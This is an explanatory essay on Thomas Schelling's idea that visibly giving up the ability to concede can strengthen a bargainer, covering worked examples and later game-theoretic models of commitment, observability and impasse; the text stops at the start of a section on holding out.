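# The paradox that being unable to concede confers bargaining power

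## Why could it help to be unable to concede?

Bargaining theory is the study of how parties who would all gain from a deal settle its terms. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that the party with less freedom often does better, even though nobody has to use a freedom they don't want. If a negotiator visibly gives up the power to concede, the other side must either concede or have no deal, and it may well prefer to concede.

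Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir of 1993, that the idea came to him in graduate school. After joining the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to postwar Europe, he spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations and kept seeing the idea at work. The 1956 essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When he shared the Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences listed among his findings, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005*, that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options.

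### A house and a bet

The essay's main example is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, which the seller knows. Schelling gives no figure for the seller, so we can assume that the seller would accept no less than $14,000 and that the buyer knows this too. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal. Both sides prefer any price between them, called the bargaining range, to no sale. A sale creates a gain of $6,000, and the price determines only how they split it. At $17,000, each side gains $3,000.

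These figures don't determine a price. Suppose the buyer offers $16,000 and swears that she will never go higher. The seller has little reason to believe her, because she would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000. If he holds out for $18,000, she has little reason to believe him either, because he would gain $2,000 by accepting $16,000. Whatever price they discuss, at least one of them would retreat from it if pressed, and the other knows it. One of them eventually concedes, but only because they believe the other won't. If the seller concedes, for example, his belief that the buyer will hold firm depends on what he thinks she has guessed about his beliefs.

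Suppose the buyer now makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party that she will forfeit $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000 for the house. The bet changes nothing for her at $16,000 or below, but any higher price would leave her with a net loss. At $17,000, for example, she would gain $3,000 from the house and forfeit $5,000, losing $2,000 overall. Walking away costs her nothing, so she would refuse any price above $16,000. A seller who has seen the bet can work this out too. He can sell at $16,000 and gain $2,000, or keep the house and gain nothing. If he sells, she gains $4,000.

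The bet is a commitment, a step by which a bargainer removes or penalizes his own later option of accepting less than a stated amount. (For a buyer, accepting less means paying more.) The bet does not force the seller to sell. As Schelling allowed, the seller might be angry enough to keep the house out of spite. The two would then be at an impasse, with no deal even though some deal would have been better for both.

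The forfeit must be large enough to stop the buyer from paying more than $16,000. At a price just above that, she would ordinarily gain almost $4,000, so the forfeit has to be at least that much. Had she staked only $3,000, she would still have paid anything up to $17,000, and a seller who saw this could have held out for $16,900, leaving her with a gain of $100 after the forfeit. Schelling makes the same point in the later book, where he says that a penalty too small to change what a player would do is just a loss the player has imposed on himself.

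The other point is that the buyer pays the forfeit only if the price is above $16,000, which she hopes to avoid. If she values the house because it is near her business, she could also make $16,000 her true limit by moving the business. But then she would be buying a house worth less to her, and she would be no better off than if she had paid the higher price. With the bet, the house is still worth $20,000 to her when she gets it for $16,000. The bet leaves prices between $14,000 and $16,000 open, and since she knows the seller's reservation price, she could have done even better by naming a figure just above $14,000 and taking nearly the whole $6,000.

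In that extreme form, the sale becomes almost an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection ends the game without a deal, so a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount. In Schelling's terms, commitment turns open-ended haggling into a two-move game in which the committed party moves first.

### Taking an option out of a game of chicken

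In a simplified version of the house sale, the buyer can stand firm at $16,000 or yield, and the seller can stand firm at $18,000 or yield. If only one yields, they trade at the other's price. If both yield, they trade at $17,000. If neither yields, there is no sale. The table gives each side's gain in thousands of dollars, with the buyer's first.

| | Seller stands firm | Seller yields |
|---|---|---|
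| **Buyer stands firm** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Buyer yields** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield, but both do worst if neither does. The name comes from two drivers who head straight at each other to see who will swerve. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the 2005 prize, describes a version in which two countries decide whether to mobilise troops over a disputed territory.

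A player's best reply is the choice that gives the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In chicken, it is best to yield if the other player stands firm, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0, and to stand firm if the other yields, for 4 instead of 3. So there are two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which each side is making its best reply. The seller yields in one and the buyer yields in the other. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. With these payoffs, each stands firm one time in three, so they lose the sale one time in nine.

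The random equilibrium can be much more wasteful than that. Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) analyzes a similar game in which two people may each claim an asset, and they fight if both do. If the asset is worth 99 and a fight costs each of them 1, each claims it 99 times in 100, and fighting uses up the asset's entire value, leaving each with an expected gain of zero. Myerson argues that people avoid this through shared expectations. If both already think of the asset as belonging to one of them, the other defers.

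Commitment is another way out, but it favors one side. When both players can yield, each has to guess what the other will do. The seller does better by standing firm only if he puts the chance of the buyer standing firm below one in three, and she has to make the same guess about him. If we remove the buyer's second row, she can only stand firm, and the seller no longer has to guess. He gets 0 by standing firm and 2 by yielding, so he yields and she gets 4.

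The bet has the same effect without deleting anything. It takes 5 off the buyer's gain wherever she yields, so her 2 becomes −3 and her 3 becomes −2. Standing firm is now better for her whatever the seller does, and she comes out ahead even though the bet raises none of her payoffs. Schelling describes commitments, threats and promises alike as a player visibly and irreversibly reducing some of his own payoffs.

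### Why losing an option can pay

Put baldly, that sounds like a mistake in reasoning. How can anyone gain from having fewer or worse options?

Losing an option cannot help a person if their circumstances stay the same. Suppose the house belongs to a city that sells it at a posted price of $17,000 and does not haggle. A buyer without the bet pays and gains $3,000, while a buyer with the bet must walk away. Let *u(a, x)* be what a person gets from action *a* when circumstances are *x*. If *x* stays the same, the largest value of *u(a, x)* over a set of actions is at most equal to the largest value over a bigger set that contains it. Dropping an option therefore makes a person worse off if they would have used it, and otherwise makes no difference.

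The argument depends on *x* staying the same. In the private sale, *x* is the seller's decision, which he makes after seeing what the buyer can do. When her list gets shorter, he changes his decision. She gives up some cells of the table, but he moves from the column that is bad for her to the one that is good for her. The rule about short and long lists doesn't apply to a comparison between two columns.

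Besides responding to the commitment, the other side must have something to lose. Schelling points out that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, moving first can never help against a rational and fully informed opponent. The opponent will pick the reply that is best for him and therefore worst for the first mover. Players of such games try to keep their plans secret, whereas the committed house buyer wants the seller to know exactly what she will do. This works only because the seller would also lose if they failed to agree.

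Dieting seems to be a counterexample. Someone who bets a friend that he will keep to his diet gains from losing an option, though nobody else seems to be responding to him. Schelling, who takes the case from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, treats it as the same tactic used on oneself. The dieter does not trust his future self at dinner, so he changes that self's incentives in advance.

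Outright weakness can protect people in the same way. A severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail protects potential victims, because a blackmailer who knows of it expects no money. A compulsory secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how she voted, so threatening her over her vote is useless. Schelling also cites a case from 1956, when the Soviet Union was reportedly pressing Japan for territory. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, publicly pointed to a clause in Japan's peace treaty that gave the United States claims of its own if Japan granted another power better territorial terms. The clause was a liability for Japan, but it also gave Japan a reason to refuse that the Soviet side could check.

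Schelling explained commitment using the doctrine of "last clear chance" from accident law. Before a collision, one driver may lose the ability to prevent it earlier than the other. The driver who could still have stopped had the last clear chance. A commitment leaves the other party with that chance. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other sees this, the other has to yield. Similarly, a legislature can attach an unwelcome clause to a bill at the very end of its session, so that the president must sign the whole bill or have none. Officials can deliberately spend a year's budget in the first few months, so that their superiors must choose between more money and a shutdown.

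The tactic is also risky, because once the buyer has committed, the seller alone decides whether the sale goes through. Her commitment should lead him to accept her terms, but if he is confused or furious, or has other reasons to keep the house that she did not know about, she can do nothing to rescue the deal.

### Unions, legislatures and Schelling's cautions

Few people can place enforceable bets on their own purchases, and Schelling acknowledged that the example was artificial. Most of his more realistic cases involve negotiators who answer to someone else.

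One example is a union that intends to insist on a wage of $2 and expects the management to counter with $1.60. Before the talks, its officials persuade the members that the company can afford $2, and perhaps even that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. By the time the talks begin, the officials could not accept less than $2 even if they wanted to, because the members would reject the deal or throw them out. The management then faces a strike that the officials cannot call off, because they themselves gave up the power to do so.

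The other example is the American executive in talks on tariffs or foreign aid. If the executive is free to make the best arrangement it can, its partners may hold out, expecting it to concede rather than break off the talks. But they can't gain a concession by waiting if Congress has written the American position into law and clearly won't meet again in time to change it.

These examples illustrate how the tactic could work, but they are not evidence that it did, or that constrained governments generally get better terms. Schelling offers his explanation of the union's behaviour only as plausible, and he warns that an observer can seldom tell whether people use such a tactic by calculation, instinct or accident. Union leaders may stir up their members because they are angry themselves.

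He drew five cautions from the examples. A commitment has no effect until the other side knows of it and believes it, so a house buyer who keeps her bet secret limits her own choices without influencing the seller. A commitment is also hard to establish, and neither side can be sure how strong it is. The union's leaders might be able to settle at $1.80 and face only some angry meetings, and they may not know this themselves. Later theorists took up this point in particular. The textbook chapter *Commitment Tactics* uses the union to illustrate commitments that a party can revoke at a cost, and Rohan Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a model of bargaining on the cost of conceding.

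The seller may also be able to bind himself, say to $19,000, and if he does so before he hears of the buyer's bet, neither can concede. The two sides also do not have equal access to the tactic. A democratic government can let public opinion limit what it can concede, which a dictatorship may find hard to copy, and in a country where courts do not enforce bets, the house buyer would need another way to commit.

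Finally, a party may commit to demanding more than the other side can give. If the seller's reservation price in the house sale were $17,000, then before the bet both sides would have accepted any price between $17,000 and $20,000, with a gain of $3,000 to share. After the bet, no price would be acceptable to both. The buyer, sure of her guess about the seller, would have prevented a sale that ordinary haggling would probably have produced.

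### Bluffs and better alternatives

Commitment differs from bluffing, although in both cases the buyer declares that she will not go above $16,000. A bluffer would actually pay up to $20,000, so if the seller holds out for $18,000 she can still give in and gain $2,000. The buyer who has made the bet is telling the truth, because the bet has made her declaration true. Schelling thought this was also a practical advantage, since true claims are easier to prove than false ones. A company can open its audited books to show that its costs are high, but only if they are. Similarly, the buyer can show the seller a signed contract for the bet.

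He also described a buyer who falls in between. She admits that she would pay $20,000 if she had to, but says she has firmly resolved, as a tactic, to stop at $16,000. If the seller gives in, it is unclear whether she fooled him, because she may not know herself what she would have done had he refused. Schelling concluded that words like "bluff" do not describe the case well. Her resolve would become a commitment if backing down had a consequence she considered worse than losing the house, such as a damaged reputation, and the seller knew this.

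A better alternative to the deal is another, separate source of strength. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Schelling's work lists the alternatives that the parties have at the outset separately from their power to change their own or each other's alternatives during the bargaining. The two can look identical to the seller. Suppose that the buyer makes no bet but finds a second house, just as good, for $16,000. She will not pay more than $16,000 for the first one either, so the seller again has to take that price or keep his house. But if he keeps it, she buys the second house and still gains $4,000, while the buyer who relied on the bet gains nothing.

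## What makes a constraint work on the other side?

The buyer's bet works only if it is hard to undo, the seller knows about it and understands it, the buyer makes it before the seller has bound himself, and it leaves a price the seller can accept. If any of these conditions fails, the buyer has given up some freedom and may get nothing for it.

### Undoing the commitment

Schelling noticed that the seller can get round this seemingly binding bet by paying the third party to cancel it. The third party collects $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which she won't do while the bet stands, so his side of the bet is worth almost nothing to him. The seller can offer him $100 and warn him that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and he will get nothing. He does better to take the $100. The seller then knows that the buyer can afford to pay up to $20,000 again, and they return to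 ordinary haggling.

The bet is weak because the forfeit only moves money from the buyer to the third party. Schelling calls this a transfer cost, as opposed to a real cost, which nobody receives. If everyone with a stake can join the negotiation, they can rearrange a transfer as they like. The buyer can protect her bet by adding real costs to cancelling it. She could choose a third party whom the seller can reach only by an expensive journey, or bet with so many people that he can't afford to deal with them all. Schelling also imagined firms that specialize in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm would refuse the $100 because taking it would ruin the rest of its business.

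Instructions to an agent raise the same problem. Suppose a board of directors has authorized the buyer's agent to pay at most $16,000. If the directors could meet that afternoon, the seller would refuse $16,000 and wait for them to raise the limit. In Schelling's version, they cannot meet again for several months, which protects the limit in the same way as Congress being out of session.

A commitment that nobody can cancel may still have a loophole. If a union has staked its officials' jobs on a wage of $2, the management could offer $1.80 plus fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly wage. The officials can then tell their members that they got the equivalent of $2, and the members can't easily prove them wrong. This helps the officials at the end of the talks but hurts them at the start, because a management that sees the loophole has less reason to believe that $2 is final.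 Vague wording has the same effect. If a union has promised its members that wages will follow "productivity", the management can point out that the word has several meanings, and the members may then be unable to tell whether the officials kept their promise.

The other side should not always attack a commitment in this way, though. A negotiator who retreats gets worse terms today and loses credibility for next time, so he may prefer an impasse unless he has an excuse. Schelling advises an opponent who wants the deal to help him find an excuse, by arguing that a moderate concession is consistent with his original position. The opponent then gives up some of the reward for winning the concession, because he can't treat it as evidence of weakness.

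Loopholes also help explain why negotiators appeal to principles. It is hard to believe that anyone is irrevocably committed to a wage of exactly $2.07½ when a slightly lower figure would do nearly as well. A commitment to raise wages with the cost of living is more convincing, even if it produces the same figure, because a negotiator who abandons the principle can't easily rely on it again.

### Showing it to the other side

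A public pledge works only if it has an audience. Suppose the union also negotiates with other employers, who would press harder if it backed down here. It can stake its reputation on $2 only if those employers will learn both what it demanded and what it accepted. A management with no other negotiations can try to keep the talks secret. If it succeeds, the union can retreat to $1.80 without damaging its reputation elsewhere, and the management knows that.

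Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that committing to a first move gives no advantage if the other side observes that move with even slight noise. In his example, two firms decide how much to produce. The table uses the payoffs that Turocy (2016) gives for this example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, with the leader's payoff listed first.

| | Follower cuts output | Follower keeps normal output |
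|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses high output** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader chooses normal output** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does. The follower then keeps normal output, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can choose high output. The follower then does best to cut back, and the leader gets 5.

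Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's choice, and the report is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is sure that the leader chose high output, he will treat any report of normal output as an error and cut back anyway. But then the leader can get 6 by switching to normal output, so the follower should not have been sure. If the follower is instead sure that the leader chose normal output, he will ignore any report of high output, and the leader gains nothing by choosing it. So if neither firm randomizes, the only equilibrium is the one where each gets 4. The same is true if the report is wrong one time in a million.

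Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. When the firms may randomize, there is also an equilibrium very close to full commitment. With an error rate of 1%, the leader chooses high output 99% of the time. The follower always cuts back after a report of high output, and does so about 49% of the time after a report of normal output. He is willing to randomize because a report of normal output is as likely to be true as false. The chance that the leader chose normal output and the report was correct (0.01 × 0.99) equals the chance that she chose high output and the report was wrong (0.99 × 0.01). The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy calculated that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is at least 75% accurate, and that at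 75% the leader still averages 4.5.

Van Damme and Hurkens gave a theory of equilibrium selection that favors the equilibrium near full commitment. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) studied where players would end up if they gradually learned or imitated what worked. Most of the processes they studied could settle on normal output, and in typical cases that was the only long-run outcome. A process in which players continuously move to the best reply led only to commitment, but Oechssler and Schlag thought it somewhat unrealistic that players would have the information it requires.

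Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reply to games with many leaders and followers, for all but exceptional payoffs. But Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that it fails when the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. Small costs of observation can be as damaging as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if the follower must pay a little to observe the leader's move, the leader does no better than if the move were invisible, though the advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that in contests where the follower can buy a more or less precise signal, an equilibrium with random choices preserves the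 full value of commitment.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the question on students in Berlin, using a game much like Bagwell's. In each of three versions, 20 leaders played five rounds, each time with a new follower. With 1% noise, 13 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. With no noise, 14 committed in the last round, and Huck and Müller suspected that some of the others had become bored. Noise seems to have made inexperienced players more cautious, but with experience they moved towards commitment, as van Damme and Hurkens would predict.

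The house sale is also less vulnerable to noise than Bagwell's example. His leader wants to cheat once the follower accommodates her, because she would get 6 instead of 5. In the game of chicken, a buyer who expects the seller to yield has no such temptation, so the outcome in which she stands firm and he yields remains an equilibrium however noisy the reports are. But the opposite outcome also remains an equilibrium, because if the seller has decided to stand firm whatever he hears about her, she does best to yield. If he could observe her perfectly, moving first would settle the matter in her favor.

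### Secret limits and bluffs

Negotiators often work under instructions that the other side cannot see, a case the economists Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai studied in *Unobserved Delegation* (1997). Suppose the directors can limit their agent to $16,000 or let him pay the full $20,000, and the seller then names a single take-it-or-leave-it price. If the seller can see a $16,000 limit, he will ask for $16,000. If he can't see the instructions, his price cannot depend on them. A secret limit then makes no difference if he asks for $16,000 or less, and if he asks for $18,000, it prevents a purchase on which the directors would have gained $2,000.

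A secret limit could still accompany a good price if sellers have come to expect such limits. The seller asks $16,000 because he thinks the agent can't go higher, and at that price the limit does the directors no harm. But this equilibrium is fragile, because the directors would do just as well by secretly setting no limit, and better if there is any chance that the seller will ask $17,000 by mistake.

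Massey (2014), in *Essays on the use of commitment and tough negotiation tactics in bargaining*, also argues that if the other side can't tell a bluff from a real commitment, it will respond to both in the same way, so a party may as well bluff and keep its freedom. When the opponent sometimes discovers a bluff, Massey finds two equilibria, one where the party commits and the opponent concedes, and one where the party bluffs and the opponent ignores it. Massey uses an evolutionary model to ask which is likely to last, and finds that real commitment does better when bluffs are easier to detect. A seller with a technology for detecting bluffs would therefore catch more of them, but in the long run he might face more buyers who have really bound themselves, which can leave him worse off.

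### Acting in time and leaving room for a deal

Schelling isolated the problem of timing by imagining a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. When two people bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. But suppose a buyer and a seller negotiate by letter, and the words take effect when the letter is signed. The buyer signs a letter committing her to pay no more than $16,000, and before it arrives the seller signs one committing him to accept no less than $19,000. There is no sale, although each acted sensibly on what they knew.

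Slow communication can favor the party who is harder to reach. If the seller can send letters but not receive them, and the buyer knows this, she knows she can't stop him from committing to $19,000. She can then avoid an impasse only by not committing to a lower price herself. But if she has already committed before he does, he gains nothing by being out when her letter arrives.

Some institutions commit themselves early so that the other side cannot commit first. Schelling mentions police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver makes any threat from the driver useless. The arrangement fails if the driver has already committed himself to a threat, because neither of them can then back down.

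A bargainer who isn't sure of the other side's limit should ask for less, because she risks demanding more than they can give. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and she thinks the seller's reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere from $14,000 to $18,000. If she commits to $16,000, she gains $4,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $2,000. If she commits to $17,000, she gains only $3,000 but gets the house three-quarters of the time, for an average of $2,250, which is the highest she can get from any commitment.

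The seller has an interest in preventing this mistake too. If he really can't accept less than $17,000, he should prove it before she makes her bet. Schelling notes that penalties for lying can help an honest party. A tax return is good evidence of someone's income partly because falsifying it is a crime. Schelling also advises such a party against opening with an exaggerated position, because after backing down from it, they will have more trouble convincing the other side of the truth.

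### When retreat has a price

Most real commitments can be broken, but only at some loss. The union's officials, for example, would suffer if they settled at $1.80 and suffer more at $1.60. Muthoo (1996) analyzed such commitments in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*. In the model, two players, A and B, divide a pie of size 1. They announce their claims at the same time, and a player who ends up with less than she claimed incurs a revocation cost, which is the loss from retreating from her commitment.

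The model also needs a rule for when the claims add up to more than 1. Muthoo uses the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, explains the usual justification, which is that two equally patient players who alternate offers with almost no delay end up close to this division.

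Suppose that each player suffers a penalty for every unit conceded from a claim, *k*<sub>A</sub> for A and *k*<sub>B</sub> for B. Their claims initially add up to the whole pie, *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B, and then A raises hers by a tiny amount. They must now settle who gets the contested amount. For each unit of it that A gives up, she loses the unit itself plus the penalty, a total of 1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>, while B loses 1 + *k*<sub>B</sub> for each unit he gives up.

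Maximizing the product of the gains means giving the sliver to whoever would lose the larger fraction of their gain by conceding it. A's fractional loss per unit is (1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>)/*x*, and B's is (1 + *k*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − *x*). If A's is larger, she gets the sliver, so she was right to raise her claim. If B's is larger, he can raise his claim instead. Neither can gain by doing so only if

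(1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>)/*x* = (1 + *k*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − *x*),

and solving for *x* gives A's share:

*x* = (1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>)/(2 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>).

This agrees with Muthoo's more general result that the equilibrium is unique and that a player's share rises with her own marginal cost of retreating.

If *k*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *k*<sub>B</sub> = 0, A gets two thirds. In the house sale, a buyer who forfeits a dollar for every dollar she retreats would get $4,000 of the $6,000 gain, and the price would be $16,000. If the two costs are equal, each side gets half, however large the costs are, so a seller who matched the buyer's arrangement would bring the price back to $17,000. Raising *k*<sub>A</sub> has diminishing returns. With *k*<sub>B</sub> still at 0, doubling *k*<sub>A</sub> from 1 to 2 raises A's share only from two thirds to three quarters.

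Nobody pays a revocation cost in this equilibrium, because the claims are compatible and nobody has to retreat. The cost still matters because it affects what each side would get by claiming more. If the seller claimed a price of $16,400 while the buyer stuck to her claim of $16,000, they would still settle at $16,000, because he can retreat for free. The buyer's advantage is also limited. If she claimed a price of $15,200 and he claimed $16,000, they would settle at $15,800. She would pay $200 less for the house but forfeit $600 for retreating by that amount, leaving her with $3,600 instead of $4,000.

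Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) applies the idea to two governments that dispute a piece of territory. An unelected government may lose almost nothing by backing down from its public demands, while a minority government in a strong democracy may lose a great deal. Muthoo predicts from the theory that the democratic government will get the better settlement, assuming at least one of the two can back down without losing much. If they have made incompatible demands and both would lose a great deal by backing down, the likely result is a stalemate.

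The precise formula depends on the rule for settling incompatible claims. Dutta replaces the Nash bargaining solution with a single further choice. When the claims add up to more than 1, each player must either stick to their own claim or accept the other's offer, and if both stick, neither gets anything. A player who accepts still faces a penalty that grows the further they retreat from their claim. In this model, A's share can be anywhere between *k*<sub>A</sub>/(1 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>) and (1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>)/(1 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>). The table compares the two models.

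| A's cost per unit | B's cost per unit | A's share with the Nash bargaining solution | A's share with one further choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.73 to 0.76 |

Dutta's model predicts a range of shares for A, which moves up as A's cost rises and narrows as either cost grows. If both costs become very large while A's stays three times B's, A gets three quarters in both models. So the finding that a higher cost of backing down helps a bargainer doesn't depend on Muthoo's rule, though his exact shares do.

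Dutta's model also shows a danger in claiming too much. Suppose each side's cost of conceding is 1 per unit given up, and A claims 0.8, leaving 0.2 for B. If B expects this, he can claim 0.45, so that the claims exceed the pie by 0.25. If B then gave in, he would get 0.2 but lose 0.25, so he would rather have no deal. If A gave in, she would get 0.55 and lose 0.25, which leaves her 0.30, so she concedes. Her large claim gave B the stronger commitment by leaving him too little to make conceding worthwhile. Both models assume that the players know these costs when they make their claims, whereas in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) they learn them only afterwards.

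## What happens when both sides bind themselves?

If the buyer and the seller each sign a binding letter and the letters cross in the post, they can lose a sale that both wanted. Schelling concluded that each of them has to allow for the chance that the other has already signed. This is the game of chicken again, and with the payoffs used earlier, signing is worthwhile only if that chance is below one in three. The two can still reach an impasse if they meet in person and hear each other perfectly, because they may not know how binding their own words are, and that uncertainty is enough to cause one.

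### Not knowing how firmly one is bound

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) was the first paper to turn Schelling's account into a formal game. As in Dutta's model in the previous section, players A and B claim shares of a pie at the same time, and if the claims are incompatible, each either sticks to their own claim or accepts the other's offer. But here each player learns their own revocation cost only after making a claim, and has to decide without knowing the other's. The union's leaders are in roughly this position, since they can't be sure how their members would take $1.80.

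Suppose the revocation cost is either zero or more than the whole pie is worth, and each side has a probability *q* of drawing the high cost. A side with the high cost never backs down, so incompatible claims lead to an impasse if both sides draw it, which happens with probability *q*².

Taking that risk can be rational. Suppose both players planned to ask for half, but A claims nearly everything instead. Assume for simplicity that anyone who turns out to have no revocation cost gives in. If A has no cost, she can still accept the half that B has left her and loses nothing. If she has the high cost and B doesn't, she gets nearly the whole pie and so gains almost half of it. If both have the high cost, she loses her half. The gain has probability *q*(1 − *q*) and the loss *q*², so the gamble is worthwhile whenever *q* is below one half.

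In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta reworked Crawford's model and proved that every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse when the probability that a commitment binds is below one half. Impasse is hardest to avoid in this case because each side can reasonably hope that the other will turn out to be free to concede.

When *q* is higher, the players can settle on compatible claims, but they may not. Take *q* = 0.9 and suppose A expects B to claim 0.95. She could avoid a clash by asking for 0.05. If she also claims 0.95, they lose the pie 81% of the time, but she averages 0.095, nearly twice what the safe claim would give her. Dutta found that for every *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players reach an impasse with probability *q*².

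### Why trying to commit beats waiting

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a starker result. In their model, each side either waits or attempts to commit at a small cost *c*. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other side's attempt and of the amount claimed. A party is bound if its attempt succeeds and free otherwise. A free party accepts whatever a bound opponent leaves. If both are free, we can assume they split the pie equally.

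Both sides then claim everything. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the reasoning in two steps. Committing to half or less is pointless, since a free party gets half from a free opponent anyway and saves the cost. So anyone who does commit will claim more than half, and any two such claims clash. A claim of 0.7 therefore clashes with the opponent's claim just as surely as a claim of 1 does, and it earns less when the opponent is free. (In practice a bargainer would leave the other side a sliver, to give them some reason to accept.)

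Now suppose B tries to commit and *q* is 0.5. If A waits, she gets nothing when B's attempt succeeds and half the pie when it fails, for an average of 0.25 of the pie. If she tries too, there are four equally likely cases. She gets the whole pie if only she is bound, half if neither is, and nothing in the other two. Her average is then 0.375 of the pie, so she should try too.

A should try to bind herself even though this creates a one-in-four chance of impasse, because she loses nothing if it happens. An impasse occurs only when B is bound to a claim for the whole pie, and A would then get nothing by conceding either. B bears the loss, because B would have got everything if A had waited. B's own attempt puts the same risk on A.

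With both attempting, each side gets everything with probability *q*(1 − *q*) and half with probability (1 − *q*)². The average is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2 = (1 − *q*²)/2.

The table gives average shares before subtracting the cost of the attempt. If neither side could commit, each would get 0.5.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of impasse if both attempt | Each side's share if both attempt | Share from waiting while the other attempts | Share from attempting while the other waits |
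|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In every row, each side does better by trying to bind itself than by waiting, whatever the other side does, but both would do better if neither tried. In the house sale, with $6,000 to share, each side would expect $2,250 at *q* = 0.5 and $570 at *q* = 0.9 if both try, compared with $3,000 from ordinary haggling.

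This changes when an attempt to commit is certain to succeed. If B commits, A should wait, because she gets nothing either way and waiting saves her the cost of committing. If B waits, A should commit and take the whole pie. The game is now chicken, with three outcomes: A takes the whole pie, B takes it, or both choose at random whether to commit. In the third, each commits with probability 1 − 2*c*. With a cost of 0.01, each commits 98% of the time, they reach an impasse 96% of the time, and each expects a gain of 0.01, which is $60 in the house sale.

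The change comes slightly before *q* reaches 1. If the opponent attempts to commit, A gains *q*(1 − *q*)/2 by attempting rather than waiting. This gain falls below any fixed cost as *q* approaches 1. With a cost of 0.01, that happens when *q* is about 0.98. Below that level, a small doubt about whether commitments hold rules out the peaceful outcomes, because the party who would otherwise defer always has some chance of winning.

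### Public demands and secret talks

In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) found a prisoner's dilemma in talks between leaders who can make public demands and who lose support at home if they settle for less. In such a game, each side does better by being aggressive, though both would prefer mutual restraint. A leader gets better terms by being the only one to make a public demand. When both leaders would suffer similar costs from backing down, both make demands too high for any agreement to satisfy, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

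Suppose two governments have 100 to divide and would normally split it equally. If only one publicly promises to get 65, it gets 65 and the other gets 35. If both promise 65, they still split it equally, but each loses domestic support worth 10 for breaking its promise, leaving 40. Each government therefore does better by promising whatever the other does, getting 65 instead of 50 if the other makes no promise and 40 instead of 35 if it does. Equal revocation costs also lead to an equal split in Muthoo's model, but there the claims are compatible and neither side incurs those costs.

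The leaders in this example at least reach an agreement. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu, 2009) models crises in which failed talks can lead to war. War is an equilibrium outcome in this model when both governments use public commitments to gain leverage, even though each knows the other's resolve. Many other explanations of war assume that governments misjudge each other's resolve.

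Both results suggest another reason for secret negotiations. In the previous section, a management kept talks secret to weaken the union's pledge. Here both sides would welcome secrecy, because it protects each from the other's pledge and from the temptation to make its own. Schelling had already suggested that two parties who fear such a stalemate may try to enforce an agreement on secrecy. They need a way to enforce it because each would gain by breaking it alone.

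### Holding out

In the models so far, bargaining ends when both sides stand firm. But in a strike or a trade dispute, the two sides can usually keep talking, and one may give in later. The harm from incompatible commitments then comes mostly from the delay.

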